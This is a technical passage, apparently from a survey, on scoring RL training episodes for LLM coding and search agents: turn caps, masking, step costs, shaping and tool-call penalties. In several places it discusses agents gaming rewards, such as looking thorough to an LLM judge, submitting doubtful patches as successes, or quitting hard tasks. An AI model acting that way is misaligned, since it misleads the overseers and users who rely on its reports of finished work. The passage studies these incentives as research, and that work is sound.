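Song and colleagues solved their problem by forcing a submission. When an attempt reaches a limit, the harness runs the tests on the code as it stands, and a passing patch earns α = 0.5 instead of 1. This is the half-grade rule in the table, with a threshold of 0.016.

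If a patch earned the full grade at the cap, as it does when submitted, the agent would have no reason to submit. The half grade keeps an incentive to submit and still gives credit to the 24.3%. A patch with a 60% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.6 if the agent submits it and 0.3 if the agent reaches the limit. An agent at turn 149 of 150 should therefore submit, and the harness prints the number of turns left after each step so that the agent can tell when the limit is near.

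Training under this rule was stable and made the agent work longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the model averaged about 94 turns before reinforcement learning and 111 after, while its success rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. The trained model ran tests and edited files more often, and its attempts clustered around 120 to 140 turns, close to the cap of 150. If the cap had taught the agent to finish early, its attempts would have become shorter. However, the partial grade and the visible countdown both reduce the pressure to finish early, and Song and colleagues did not separate their effects.

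Other training runs grade unfinished work without a penalty for being cut off. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) scores the final result with hidden tests, whether the agent ended the episode itself or ran out of turns or context. PSRL's training loop does the same.

The rule works only if the interrupted attempt has produced something to grade. A half-written solution to a mathematics problem usually contains no answer, whereas a coding agent's files can be graded in whatever state they are in. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems into one prompt and gives credit for each correct answer the model completes before the cutoff. In one example with three problems, four responses complete zero, one, two and one correct answers, so they score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The mean is 1/3, which gives the first response a negative advantage and the third a positive one. Leaving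 out every interrupted response would discard that comparison.

Together AI object to grading coding agents this way because an agent may stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and carry on until the limit. If the patch is then rewarded, training reinforces every step of the attempt, including the aimless ones. Together AI argue that these habits accumulate and eventually cause the reward to collapse. Giving half credit weakens the effect but does not remove it, since a reward of 0.5 is still above the mean of a group in which most attempts fail.

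### Masking the attempt

In July 2025, Together AI published an alternative called compact filtering, which masks every attempt that reaches a limit, whether or not its patch would pass. Only a deliberate submission can earn a reward, which they expect will encourage the agent to test its work rigorously and be confident in it before submitting.

In a reported comparison of training Qwen3-14B with and without compact filtering, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward, but this is only one comparison on one model. In another run with the filter, the agent took more environment steps on average as training went on, and its average response became shorter because it was thinking less on each turn.

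The rise in steps is evidence against the idea that every turn cap trains agents to quit. It is consistent with the calculation above, because masking removes the penalty for being interrupted during a useful check. It does not show how the same agent would have behaved if interrupted attempts had scored 0.

In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents train other agents, episodes also became longer after reinforcement learning. Under a 600-second limit, the untrained model had no timeouts, while most trained checkpoints had between 4 and 22. The training methods varied, so this result does not favour a particular scoring rule.

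Taking more turns doesn't always mean working more carefully. *T1* (2026), a report on training terminal agents, describes a run in which summarising the full history failed 98.3% of the time because of a mismatched setting. The agents lost track of what they had done and repeated it. Average turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts reached their time limits. Together AI, however, describe their trained agent looking for edge cases and running existing tests, so useful work plausibly explains at least some of its extra steps.

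#### Where the idea came from

Together AI adapted the filter from *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to solve mathematics problems in one long response. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and by default an overlong response received a punitive reward. The developers, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, considered this penalty noise because it could punish sound reasoning for its length. They tried masking overlong responses, calling this overlong filtering, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36.

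They then proposed a gradual penalty, soft overlong punishment. For a response of length L, they add to the ordinary reward

0, if L ≤ 16,384 tokens,
(16,384 − L) / 4,096, if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480,
−1, if L > 20,480.

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 20,480 tokens a correct answer scores 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong one. But the penalty can make a short guess score better on average than long work. Before the penalty, a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so a deduction of 0.5 cancels a gain of 25 percentage points in the chance of being right. The AIME score rose from 38 to 41 when the developers added this penalty.

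Soft punishment encourages the model to finish within the limit, whereas filtering only removes the punishment for exceeding it. *DAPO* lists both among the steps that raised the score from 30 to 50, but most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering, according to the documentation of verl, the training software it used.

#### The case against masking

kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, quotes that documentation in an argument against masking. Masking creates no pressure against the behaviour it hides. If an agent loops until the limit and every such attempt drops out of the loss, training never discourages looping. At deployment there is no mask, and the user gets the interrupted attempt. Since harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, the filter also removes a disproportionate share of the attempts at hard problems. kalomaze would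 rather keep interrupted attempts as failures or shape the reward directly.

A second objection concerns the baseline. *DAPO* computes advantages for the whole group before masking the overlong attempts. The masked attempts don't update the model directly, but their scores still change the other attempts' advantages. Suppose two attempts pass, one submits a wrong patch, and one reaches the cap with a score of 0. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are as follows.

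| Attempt | Cut-off attempt left out of the mean | Cut-off attempt kept in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| Passes | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| Submits a wrong patch | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| Reaches the cap | masked | masked |

The mean is 2/3 in the first column and 1/2 in the second. Keeping the cut-off attempt in the mean makes the wrong submission look less bad and the passes look better. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, deliberately follows the second column by masking attempts that exceed the turn or token limit but keeping their rewards in the group statistics.

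This brings back some of the pressure to submit early, because the lower mean gives extra credit to every attempt that ends in a submission. Agents that submit at once always get this credit, while those that run another check get it only if they are not cut off. If half of the agents in the earlier example submit at once and the groups are large, a check now has to raise the chance of passing by about 0.0008 to be worthwhile. That is roughly one fortieth of the threshold under a zero score, so the bias hardly matters when cut-offs are rare. With h = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.12. A zero score would then require a gain of 0.6, which is impossible because the patch already has a 60% chance of passing.

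#### What the experiments found

The evidence partly supports kalomaze's first objection. *VL Norm* (2025) tested filtering and soft punishment on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model and found neither effective. Filtering gave the longest responses, probably because a masked response is not penalized, and soft punishment gave the shortest, which limited exploration and performance.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of overlong responses that it masked when training coding models. More masking made responses grow faster towards the limit, and masking 30% of overlong responses had nearly the same effect on growth as masking all of them. Full masking also made performance rise quickly and then decline. The best results came from a conditional mask, which leaves an overlong response out of the loss only if it meets further requirements, such as not being repetitive.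 Repetitive responses can therefore still count against the model, which addresses much of kalomaze's complaint.

kalomaze's case is weaker for Open-R1, a training project at Hugging Face. The project's developers called filtering essential to stability, but later found that rewards rose during training while results on separate tests got worse. They proposed fixing this with larger batches. kalomaze suspects the mask and doubts that the published curves support the batch-size explanation, but concedes that too many other factors differ to establish the cause.

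For coding agents, the two most direct comparisons disagree. Together AI found that masking helped to prevent collapse, while Song and colleagues found that it caused collapse. In Song and colleagues' runs, reward declined continuously under masking, whereas the half-grade rule gave steady growth and longer attempts. To explain the disagreement, they note that Together AI used easier tasks and trained a model without first showing it demonstrations. Another possible reason follows from kalomaze's argument. If a fifth of the attempts end in repeated checks without a submission, masking does not discourage that habit, while a half grade makes submission more rewarding. Nobody has tested this explanation separately. Neither result justifies a general claim that masking stabilises the training of agents.

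### Estimating the value of an unfinished attempt

The fourth rule scores an interrupted attempt by how likely it was to succeed. If the estimate were exact, an interruption would not lower the agent's average score, and any useful check would be worth making. Partial-episode bootstrapping uses the same idea, but a coding agent trained by group comparison has no critic, so the estimate has to come from somewhere else.

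*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge to score attempts. Its method, Contextual Early Reward, stops each attempt after 40 turns if the agent has not already submitted. The judge then scores the transcript against a weighted list of criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code and whether it checked for regressions after an edit. A stronger model writes the criteria in advance by comparing past successes and failures on the same task. The judge's scores replace the test results in the group comparison, and no tests are run during training.

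The judge's estimates of the chance of success only need to get the differences between attempts in a group right, because subtracting the group mean removes any error the attempts share, such as an overestimate of 0.2 on every one. The judge often gets these differences wrong. Yao and colleagues looked at 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test results, and the judge ranked the pair in the same order as the tests in 60.9% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from events after turn 40 that no judge could have foreseen.

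Even so, agents trained with the early reward did slightly better than those trained on complete attempts. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three splits of SWE-bench Verified, with 250 training tasks in each. The model solved 44.5% of the test tasks before training, 49.7% after ordinary training on full attempts, and 51.6% after training with the early reward. At a matched point in training, the early-reward runs had used 52.7% fewer tokens than ordinary training, counting the judge's tokens but not the preparation of the criteria.

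The 1.9-point difference is small, and luck in training could account for some of it, because the published error ranges of about one point either way cover variation in testing but not between training runs. A control in which agents finished their attempts but learned only from the first 40 turns reached 49.8%, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from concentrating on early turns. It more likely comes from the judge's ability to distinguish between attempts within a group that all passed or all failed. Full-attempt training discarded 34.3% of its groups because their final rewards were identical, while training with the early reward discarded 9.9%.

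For an attempt that would have gone past turn 40, this method never rewards or penalises the eventual decision to submit, but it can reward checking directly because 29% of the criteria concern validation. This removes one reason to hurry but may add a different fault, because an agent could learn to look thorough to the judge without improving its patch. Yao and colleagues did not report this happening, but it is possible because the judge disagrees with the tests on two in five pairs.

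Other researchers use estimates more selectively. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) trains search agents and estimates a value only for attempts that it abandons to save computation. An attempt that reaches the interaction limit still receives whatever reward the environment returns. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ends an attempt when a predictor is confident enough that it will succeed or fail, and uses the prediction as the reward. Some of its configurations run a quarter of the attempts in each group to completion, so part of the training signal still comes from real outcomes.

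Cutting an attempt short can also improve the credit that earlier actions receive. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, study agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. An agent may ask several good questions, lose track of the answers and then spend many turns without making progress. Zou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about a critic-based method, enough of these unproductive turns can make the expected advantage of the good early questions negative, so training would discourage them.

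One method stops an attempt when it seems to have stalled. In a number-guessing game, for example, the harness ends the attempt as soon as the agent makes a guess that contradicts earlier feedback. With group-relative training, this raised success on the game from 61.3% to 91.4%, although the gains on several other tasks were only a few points. The method ends an attempt once further turns have stopped helping, whereas a fixed cap may interrupt an agent one turn before it would have submitted a correct answer.

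Predicting outcomes early is harder when the decisive action comes late. For example, a coding agent can follow a wrong theory for thirty turns and find the bug on the next one. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that early stopping works best in mathematics, where an early mistake usually ruins the rest, and that it has not been established whether this carries over to agent tasks whose rewards are decided late. The survey also describes how Kimi k1.5's developers avoided scoring unfinished work. They stored interrupted responses and resumed them in a later training step, so that a long response could eventually be finished and scored, though its earlier parts came from an older version of the model.

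## Step costs, length penalties and discounting

A step cost subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every turn. It applies to every attempt, even if the agent submits on turn 5 of 40, whereas the score for an interrupted attempt matters only when attempts reach a limit.

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates the effect with a grid of four columns and three rows, with one blocked cell. An exit worth 1 point is in the top-right corner, and an exit worth −1 is directly below it. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives a penalty for each move until it reaches an exit. According to Czech Technical University's *Grid-world ad Russell*, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise at right angles to it.

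The good exit is five moves from the start, and the bad one is four. If every move went as intended, the bad exit would be the better choice once a move cost more than 2 points, the difference in value between the exits. With unreliable moves, the threshold is about 1.65. Above it, the best policy from any cell is to head for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. When a move costs less than about 0.02, the agent avoids all risk of entering the bad exit. In the cell to the left of that exit, it pushes against the blocked cell until a slip carries it sideways, because a slip while pushing in that direction can never take it into the exit. If moves earned points instead of costing them, the agent would avoid both exits and never finish.

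A coding agent's step cost might be only a hundredth of the reward for success. But over dozens of turns, the total can exceed the reward the agent expects, because success is uncertain.

### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add small rewards or costs to guide an agent, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any number that the designer assigns to state s. For a move from s to s′, the safe addition is

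F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If an attempt lasts T steps, most of these terms cancel when added up. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the total reward changes by

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The agent can't influence the potential of its starting state. If the designer also gives every final state a potential of 0, the extra rewards change the total reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. A single step may still carry a positive extra reward, even on a path that loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only the discounted sum of the extra rewards is fixed, which is enough to stop an agent from profiting by looping.

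A step cost almost fits this form. Without discounting, a designer could set the potential to −0.01 times the number of turns taken so far. Each turn would then lower the potential by 0.01, just as a step cost lowers the reward. But when the episode ended, the potential would return to 0, and the agent would regain all the points it had lost. An ordinary step cost is never returned, so an agent that stops after 5 turns loses 0.35 fewer points than one that stops after 40. This difference arises only because the agent can choose when to stop. In a task that never ends, every policy loses the same amount on every step, so the best policy doesn't change.

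Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any addition without the potential-based form, some task exists in which it makes a worse policy look best. In the *Robusta* (2021) version of the theorem, no policy that is optimal with the addition in such a task is optimal without it. This doesn't happen in every task. With a step cost of 0.01 per move, the grid-world agent still heads for the good exit. Whether a step cost changes what a coding agent should do depends on the size of the cost, how many turns remain and how likely the agent is to succeed.

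### The break-even point

With a step cost of 0.01 per turn and a reward of 1 for success, 40 more turns subtract 0.40 from the return. Continuing therefore has a higher expected return than quitting only if the chance of success is above 40%. At a 30% chance, continuing adds 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 to the expected return and quitting adds 0, so training favours giving up on a task that the agent would solve three times in ten. In general, n more turns at a step cost of c raise the expected return only if they raise the chance of success by more than c × n.

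This calculation assumes that the agent must do all 40 turns before it can succeed, as it might in a long rewrite. Continuing is more worthwhile if the agent can succeed on any turn. For example, if each turn has a 2% chance of revealing the bug and the agent can submit as soon as it finds it, each turn adds 0.02 to the expected reward, which is more than the step cost of 0.01. The agent then gains by continuing as long as the chance stays at 2%.

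For the agent that already has a patch with a 60% chance of passing, a one-turn check is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point. The threshold was 3.2 points under a zero score and a 5% risk of interruption, so the step cost puts less pressure on this agent to submit early. However, a step cost can also encourage an agent with no patch to give up, because ending the attempt saves points, while the zero score affected only agents with something to lose.

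The user may want the agent to stop to save this cost. Suppose a turn costs the user 5 cents and a fixed bug is worth $5. A turn then costs 1% of the fix's value, so a step cost of 0.01 matches the user's interests. If the fix is worth $50, the matching step cost is 0.001, and the 40-turn attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 4%. An agent trained with a step cost of 0.01 would stop too early when that chance was between 4% and 40%. Developers usually apply one step cost to a whole set of tasks, so it will be too high for some of them even if it is right on average.

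### When every attempt fails

Group-relative training can make even a tiny step cost matter. Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 turns. At a cost of 0.01 a turn, their rewards range from −0.05 to −0.40, with a mean of −0.225 and a standard deviation of about 0.115.

| Turns | Reward at 0.01 a turn | Advantage | Reward at 0.001 a turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
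| 5 | −0.05 | +1.53 | −0.005 | +1.53 |
| 10 | −0.10 | +1.09 | −0.010 | +1.09 |
| 20 | −0.20 | +0.22 | −0.020 | +0.22 |
| 30 | −0.30 | −0.65 | −0.030 | −0.65 |
| 40 | −0.40 | −1.53 | −0.040 | −1.53 |

The fastest failure gets an advantage of about +1.5, nearly as much as the +1.73 for the only successful attempt in the earlier group of four. Making the step cost ten times smaller doesn't change this advantage, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. (Some implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the advantage does shrink when the penalty is extremely small.) If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as Together AI do, the fastest failure's advantage is 0.175 with a step cost of 0.01 per turn and 0.0175 with a step cost of 0.001.

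If the 40-turn attempt succeeds and the other seven fail, then at a step cost of 0.01 a turn the success scores 0.60 and has an advantage of about +2.5. The 5-turn failure still scores slightly above the group's mean, with an advantage of about +0.2, so training makes both attempts more likely. At 0.001 a turn, the success raises the mean enough to give all seven failures negative advantages. Lowering the step cost therefore helps in groups with some successes but not in groups where every attempt fails.

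Groups fail completely more often on harder tasks. If an agent solves a task once in twenty attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time. The agent learns nothing from those groups unless there is a step cost, in which case it learns to fail sooner. It will then solve fewer hard tasks, so a larger share of its groups will fail completely. Developers who discard groups with identical scores can prevent this by comparing the test results before they subtract the step cost. If they compare the scores afterwards, failed attempts of different lengths have different scores, so the group stays in the batch.

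### Charging for length in other ways

A developer can reduce the reward only for correct attempts, penalize turns only after a set number, or discount the final reward, instead of penalizing every attempt. The table compares these choices for an agent that has used five turns and has a patch with a 60% chance of passing. Success is 1 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise, and n is the total number of turns.

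| Design | Reward | Gain needed from a one-turn check | 5-turn failure against 40-turn failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on every attempt | success − 0.01n | 0.010 | 0.35 higher |
| Reduction for correct attempts | success × (1 − 0.01n) | 0.006 | equal |
| Cost after 20 free turns | success − 0.01 × max(0, n − 20) | any gain | 0.20 higher |
| Discounting | success × 0.99ⁿ | 0.006 | equal |

When the penalty for extra turns applies only to correct attempts, a group of eight failures produces no update. An agent without a working patch has no reason to quit, because another turn lowers its reward only if it eventually succeeds. But an agent with a promising patch still has some reason to submit it unchecked.

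Making the first turns free removes both pressures early in an attempt. In the group of eight failures, a 20-turn allowance gives the attempts of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns the same advantage, about +0.85. The agent learns to avoid going past turn 20 but has no reason to quit on turn 5. *DAPO*'s gradual penalty for overlong responses works the same way, with an allowance in tokens.

With discounting at γ = 0.99, a success on turn 8 is worth 0.92 and a success on turn 40 is worth 0.67. A failure that scores 0 is worth 0 whenever it happens, so discounting favours quick success without favouring quick failure. An agent with a 5% chance of solving the task in 40 turns expects about 0.03 from continuing and nothing from quitting. Discounting can still reward an agent for submitting work it could have improved. If its patch has a 60% chance of passing and it could raise that to 85% with another 40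 turns, continuing is worth 0.67 × 0.85 = 0.57, less than the 0.60 it expects from submitting now.

This changes if failure has a negative score. A score of −1 is discounted to −0.95 if the agent fails after 5 turns and to −0.67 if it fails after 40, so an agent that expects to fail would do best by using up its turns.

Neither discounting nor a length penalty applied only to correct attempts penalizes long failures, even though the developer pays for their computing time. To learn to abandon hopeless tasks, an agent needs some reward for doing so. Unless the developer can tell hopeless tasks from hard ones, that reward will also encourage the agent to abandon tasks it might have solved.

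### Why developers penalise tool calls

Many of the tool calls agents make are unnecessary. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. A separate model judged that 68.0% of the tool calls could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring one without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

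The figure depends on the judge. In a second set of 7,964 calls, a mechanical test for near-duplicates flagged 1,307, and the judge labelled 99.8% of these removable. That supports the judge's labels for near-duplicates but doesn't test its labels for other calls. In some attempts, the unnecessary calls are obvious. In one, the 27-billion-parameter model found a clinical trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call. It then made 13 more calls, seven of which searched for the same trial again. After training with a penalty for tool calls, it reached the same correct answer in three calls.

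Each unnecessary call also adds computation to later turns, because its result stays in the conversation and the model has to process it again every time it writes. Training cut the 9-billion-parameter model's average calls per question from 8.26 to 3.42, and the text it processed from about 104,000 tokens to 35,000.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make needless tool calls. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) show a small model that, after training with tools, uses them even for trivial questions. Under a pure outcome reward, a correct answer scores the same with or without the needless call.

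There is also some evidence that agents which make fewer tool calls make better ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents that think at length before acting with agents that think briefly and call tools often. More than 70% of the first group's calls succeeded, a substantially higher rate than the second group's, and the first group also performed better on the tasks. But the groups differed in how much they thought as well as how often they called tools, so the comparison doesn't show that penalizing calls would produce the same improvement.

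### When agents stop using tools

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, train web-research agents with a reward that multiplies three numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second falls as the agent makes more tool calls, and the third falls as it writes more tokens. For tool calls, the factor is

r = 2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1), with δ = (C − C_min) / C_min,

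where C is the number of calls in the attempt and C_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. A correct attempt with C_min calls gets a factor of 1. With twice as many calls it gets 0.54, and with three times as many, 0.24.

When Xie and colleagues removed the correctness factor from the reward, the agent almost stopped using tools. On GAIA it averaged 0.07 rounds of tool calls and answered 13.6% of questions correctly, compared with 20.13 rounds and 69.9% with the full reward. This is an extreme case because the altered reward rewarded only brevity. It shows that a model can quickly learn to do almost nothing when training rewards that, but it doesn't show that a modest step cost combined with a reward for success would have the same result.

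Training with the full reward cut a 30-billion-parameter research agent's rounds on GAIA from 20.56 to 10.61 and raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 70.9%. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, rounds fell from 63.70 to 47.63 and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.7%. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning on short, successful examples before reinforcement learning. On a second model, Xie and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without the efficiency factors. The factors cut rounds on BrowseComp from 74.10 to 47.22 but lowered accuracy by about one point. On GAIA, they raised accuracy by nearly six points.

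The agents also made fewer long, failed searches on BrowseComp, although the reward for a wrong attempt does not depend on its length. Habits that the model learns from successful attempts evidently carry over to unsuccessful ones. This helps when the habit is to avoid repeating a search, but a model could also carry over a tendency to avoid searching altogether.

A moving standard such as C_min can encourage that reluctance. Suppose one attempt guesses the right answer without tools, while another finds it with three searches. C_min is then 0. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so δ becomes very large for the attempt with three searches, and its reward falls almost to 0. Training would then treat that attempt as little better than a wrong answer. Their agents did not collapse under the full reward, perhaps because lucky guesses are rare on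 questions this hard.

#### OTC and the collapse at 27 billion parameters

OTC also rewards correct answers more when they need fewer tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes it as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. Ye and colleagues implemented OTC-PO, a version for group-relative training, and used it to train Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. Like *SlimSearcher*, OTC-PO compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls.

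With a 27-billion-parameter model, the average number of tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the agent again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training fell. Ye and colleagues evaluated a version saved before the collapse. On GAIA, the penalty had roughly halved the number of calls, from 10.66 for the original model to 5.57, without lowering the share of questions solved (52.1%, against 51.3% for the original).

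Wrong answers earned no reward, however short, so a preference for fast failure can't explain this collapse. A more likely explanation is that attempts without tools score highest on questions the model can answer from memory, and the model may then become less willing to search on other questions too. Eventually no attempt in a group uses a tool. All the attempts then get the same efficiency reward, and if all their answers are wrong, they get the same correctness reward too. The model has no attempt left from which to learn that searching helps. Ye and colleagues describe both the shifting standard and the loss of contrast within groups, though they did not test each separately.

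The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse under OTC-PO. On GAIA, it cut their tool calls by 39% and 50% and left success rates almost unchanged. These results do not establish that larger models are more vulnerable, because the 27-billion-parameter runs also used a higher learning rate, and Ye and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes another competitor, reports that OTC lost accuracy on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by 14.2% in one case. That comparison is uneven, because OTC was allowed three tool calls and *AdaTIR*'s own method only one.

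### Making the penalty fit the task

A uniform penalty takes no account of how much work a task needs. Chen and colleagues argue that a strong penalty early in training is especially harmful, because the model may learn to avoid tools before it has discovered when they help. Their method, EAPO, weakens the penalty on questions that the model often gets wrong. If R is the original reward and d is the share of failed attempts in the group, the adjusted reward is

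[d + (1 − d) × e^(−(C − C_min))] × R.

Under EAPO, a correct attempt with two more tool calls than the shortest correct one earns a reward of 0.35 if a quarter of the group failed, and 0.89 if seven eighths failed. The agent therefore loses little reward by working longer on a hard question. An attempt that uses no tools is not penalized. EAPO also disables the tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, which shows whether the model could have answered without them.

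On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO scored 54.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer and made 1.99 calls per question. When trained without the reward adjustment, it scored 51.2 and made 3.49 calls. A penalty can therefore improve both accuracy and efficiency, but Chen and colleagues found that making the penalty too strong reduced accuracy.

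Ye and colleagues instead give each task a fixed budget. Before training, a judge model reduces a known successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. In CARE-PO, a correct attempt earns

1 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (1 − u)),

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and g sets the price of a call. The cost u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent failed to find. Exact repeats count twice. With a budget of four calls and g = 1, a correct attempt that finds all the evidence scores 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. A correct guess without any calls scores 1.00, so it is no longer the best possible result.

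A wrong attempt earns partial credit of up to 0.45 for the evidence it found, while any correct attempt earns at least 0.5. A wrong attempt that finds no evidence scores 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. Ye and colleagues also add the known successful attempt to every group. If all the model's own attempts stop using tools and fail, the added attempt raises the group's mean reward and so gives the failed attempts negative advantages.

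With these changes, none of the three models collapsed. In the 1,000-step run with the 27-billion-parameter model, the agent settled at about three calls per attempt, and its success rate in training did not decline. Users can ask for more or less effort with a tag in the prompt. With the low-effort tag, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 57.4% of the GAIA questions using 5.20 calls, compared with 51.3% using 10.66 calls before training.

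Making fewer calls reduced performance on some tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model with the low-effort tag, the judge classed about a fifth of the removed calls as necessary. The success rate barely changed on GAIA but fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on 2Wiki, a benchmark of mostly two-step questions. These questions had fewer redundant calls to remove, so the model dropped useful ones as well.

A developer who never penalizes failed attempts would miss much of the saving seen on GAIA. Before training, 15.6% of the 9-billion-parameter model's attempts reached the cap of 20 calls. Almost all of these ended in a wrong answer, and they used more than a third of all the model's calls. With the low-effort tag, only 1.4% of attempts reached the cap, and this drop accounts for more than half of the total reduction in calls.

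#### How much slack to allow

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, tested how generous a budget should be. They train agents to use simulated services such as banking, calendars and shopping. Each task comes with a reference solution, and part of the reward depends on how many of its steps the agent completes. Extra calls give the agent more chances to match a step, so this part of the reward encourages it to call too many tools. To counter that, Abdelaziz and colleagues add

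−0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B,

where B is one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up. If the reference uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. At nine calls the formula gives −0.25, which enters the total reward with a weight of 0.15 and lowers it by less than 0.04.

They then retrained a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with no slack, so that every call beyond the reference number was penalized, and once with no penalty. The table shows the results on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests tool use over several steps, and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

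| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 25.0 |
| Penalty with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Penalty with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 |

A penalty with slack did best on both benchmarks, while a penalty with no slack did worse than no penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that a strict budget penalizes legitimate exploration, such as looking up information before acting. An agent rarely knows the shortest route in advance, and a budget that allows only the reference number of calls leaves none for finding it.

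The size of the effect is uncertain. On a third benchmark, T-Eval, the version without slack scored slightly higher than the version with it. When Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the same reward but generated the training data with a different model, the BFCL score of the same 4-billion-parameter model changed by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points lost by removing the slack. The result also depends on knowing a reference solution. A developer can count the calls needed to transfer money between two simulated accounts, but it is much harder to estimate how many turns an agent needs to find an unfamiliar bug.

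## The finish action: declaring success and admitting failure

An agent that has failed to fix the DeepChem bug can submit a doubtful patch, keep working, or end the attempt with a note that it has no fix. A developer would often prefer the note to a wrong patch, but a pure outcome reward gives both 0. If the doubtful patch passes with probability q, submitting it earns an average reward of q. Submitting is therefore better for the agent than admitting failure at any q above 0, even 1%, because the reward doesn't penalize a false claim of success.

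*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same incentive in tests of knowledge. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, a model scores best by always guessing. The paper lists SWE-bench, the benchmark of software issues from which SWE-bench Verified comes, as grading patches this way.

Under group-relative training, the agent learns to prefer a doubtful patch to an admission of failure, because only the patch has a chance of passing. In the earlier group of one pass and three failures, a note admitting failure would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong patch declared a success, so training would discourage both equally. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, concludes that a binary reward gives the model no useful signal about when to abstain.

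### The threshold for submitting

A developer can change this by subtracting λ points for a failed submission, by giving a points for an admitted failure, or both. Submitting then earns 1 with probability q and −λ otherwise, so its expected reward is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This exceeds the reward for admitting failure if

q > (a + λ) / (1 + λ).

| Penalty for a failed submission (λ) | Reward for admitting failure (a) | Submit if q is above |
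|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Researchers have tried several of these combinations on question answering. *I-CALM* (2026) tells models in the prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses both rules with a threshold of 0.75.

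Those two rules lead to the same decision for a model that answers a single question, but they create very different incentives for an agent that can keep working. An agent without a patch on turn 1 gains nothing by quitting if λ = 3 and a = 0, but if λ = 0 and a = 0.75, it can quit and immediately collect three quarters of the full reward.

Either rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of success, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a similar rule. If λ is 1 and an agent treats its patches as 60% likely to pass when only 30% do, it will submit them and lose an average of 0.4 points per submission.

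### The effect of penalizing wrong submissions

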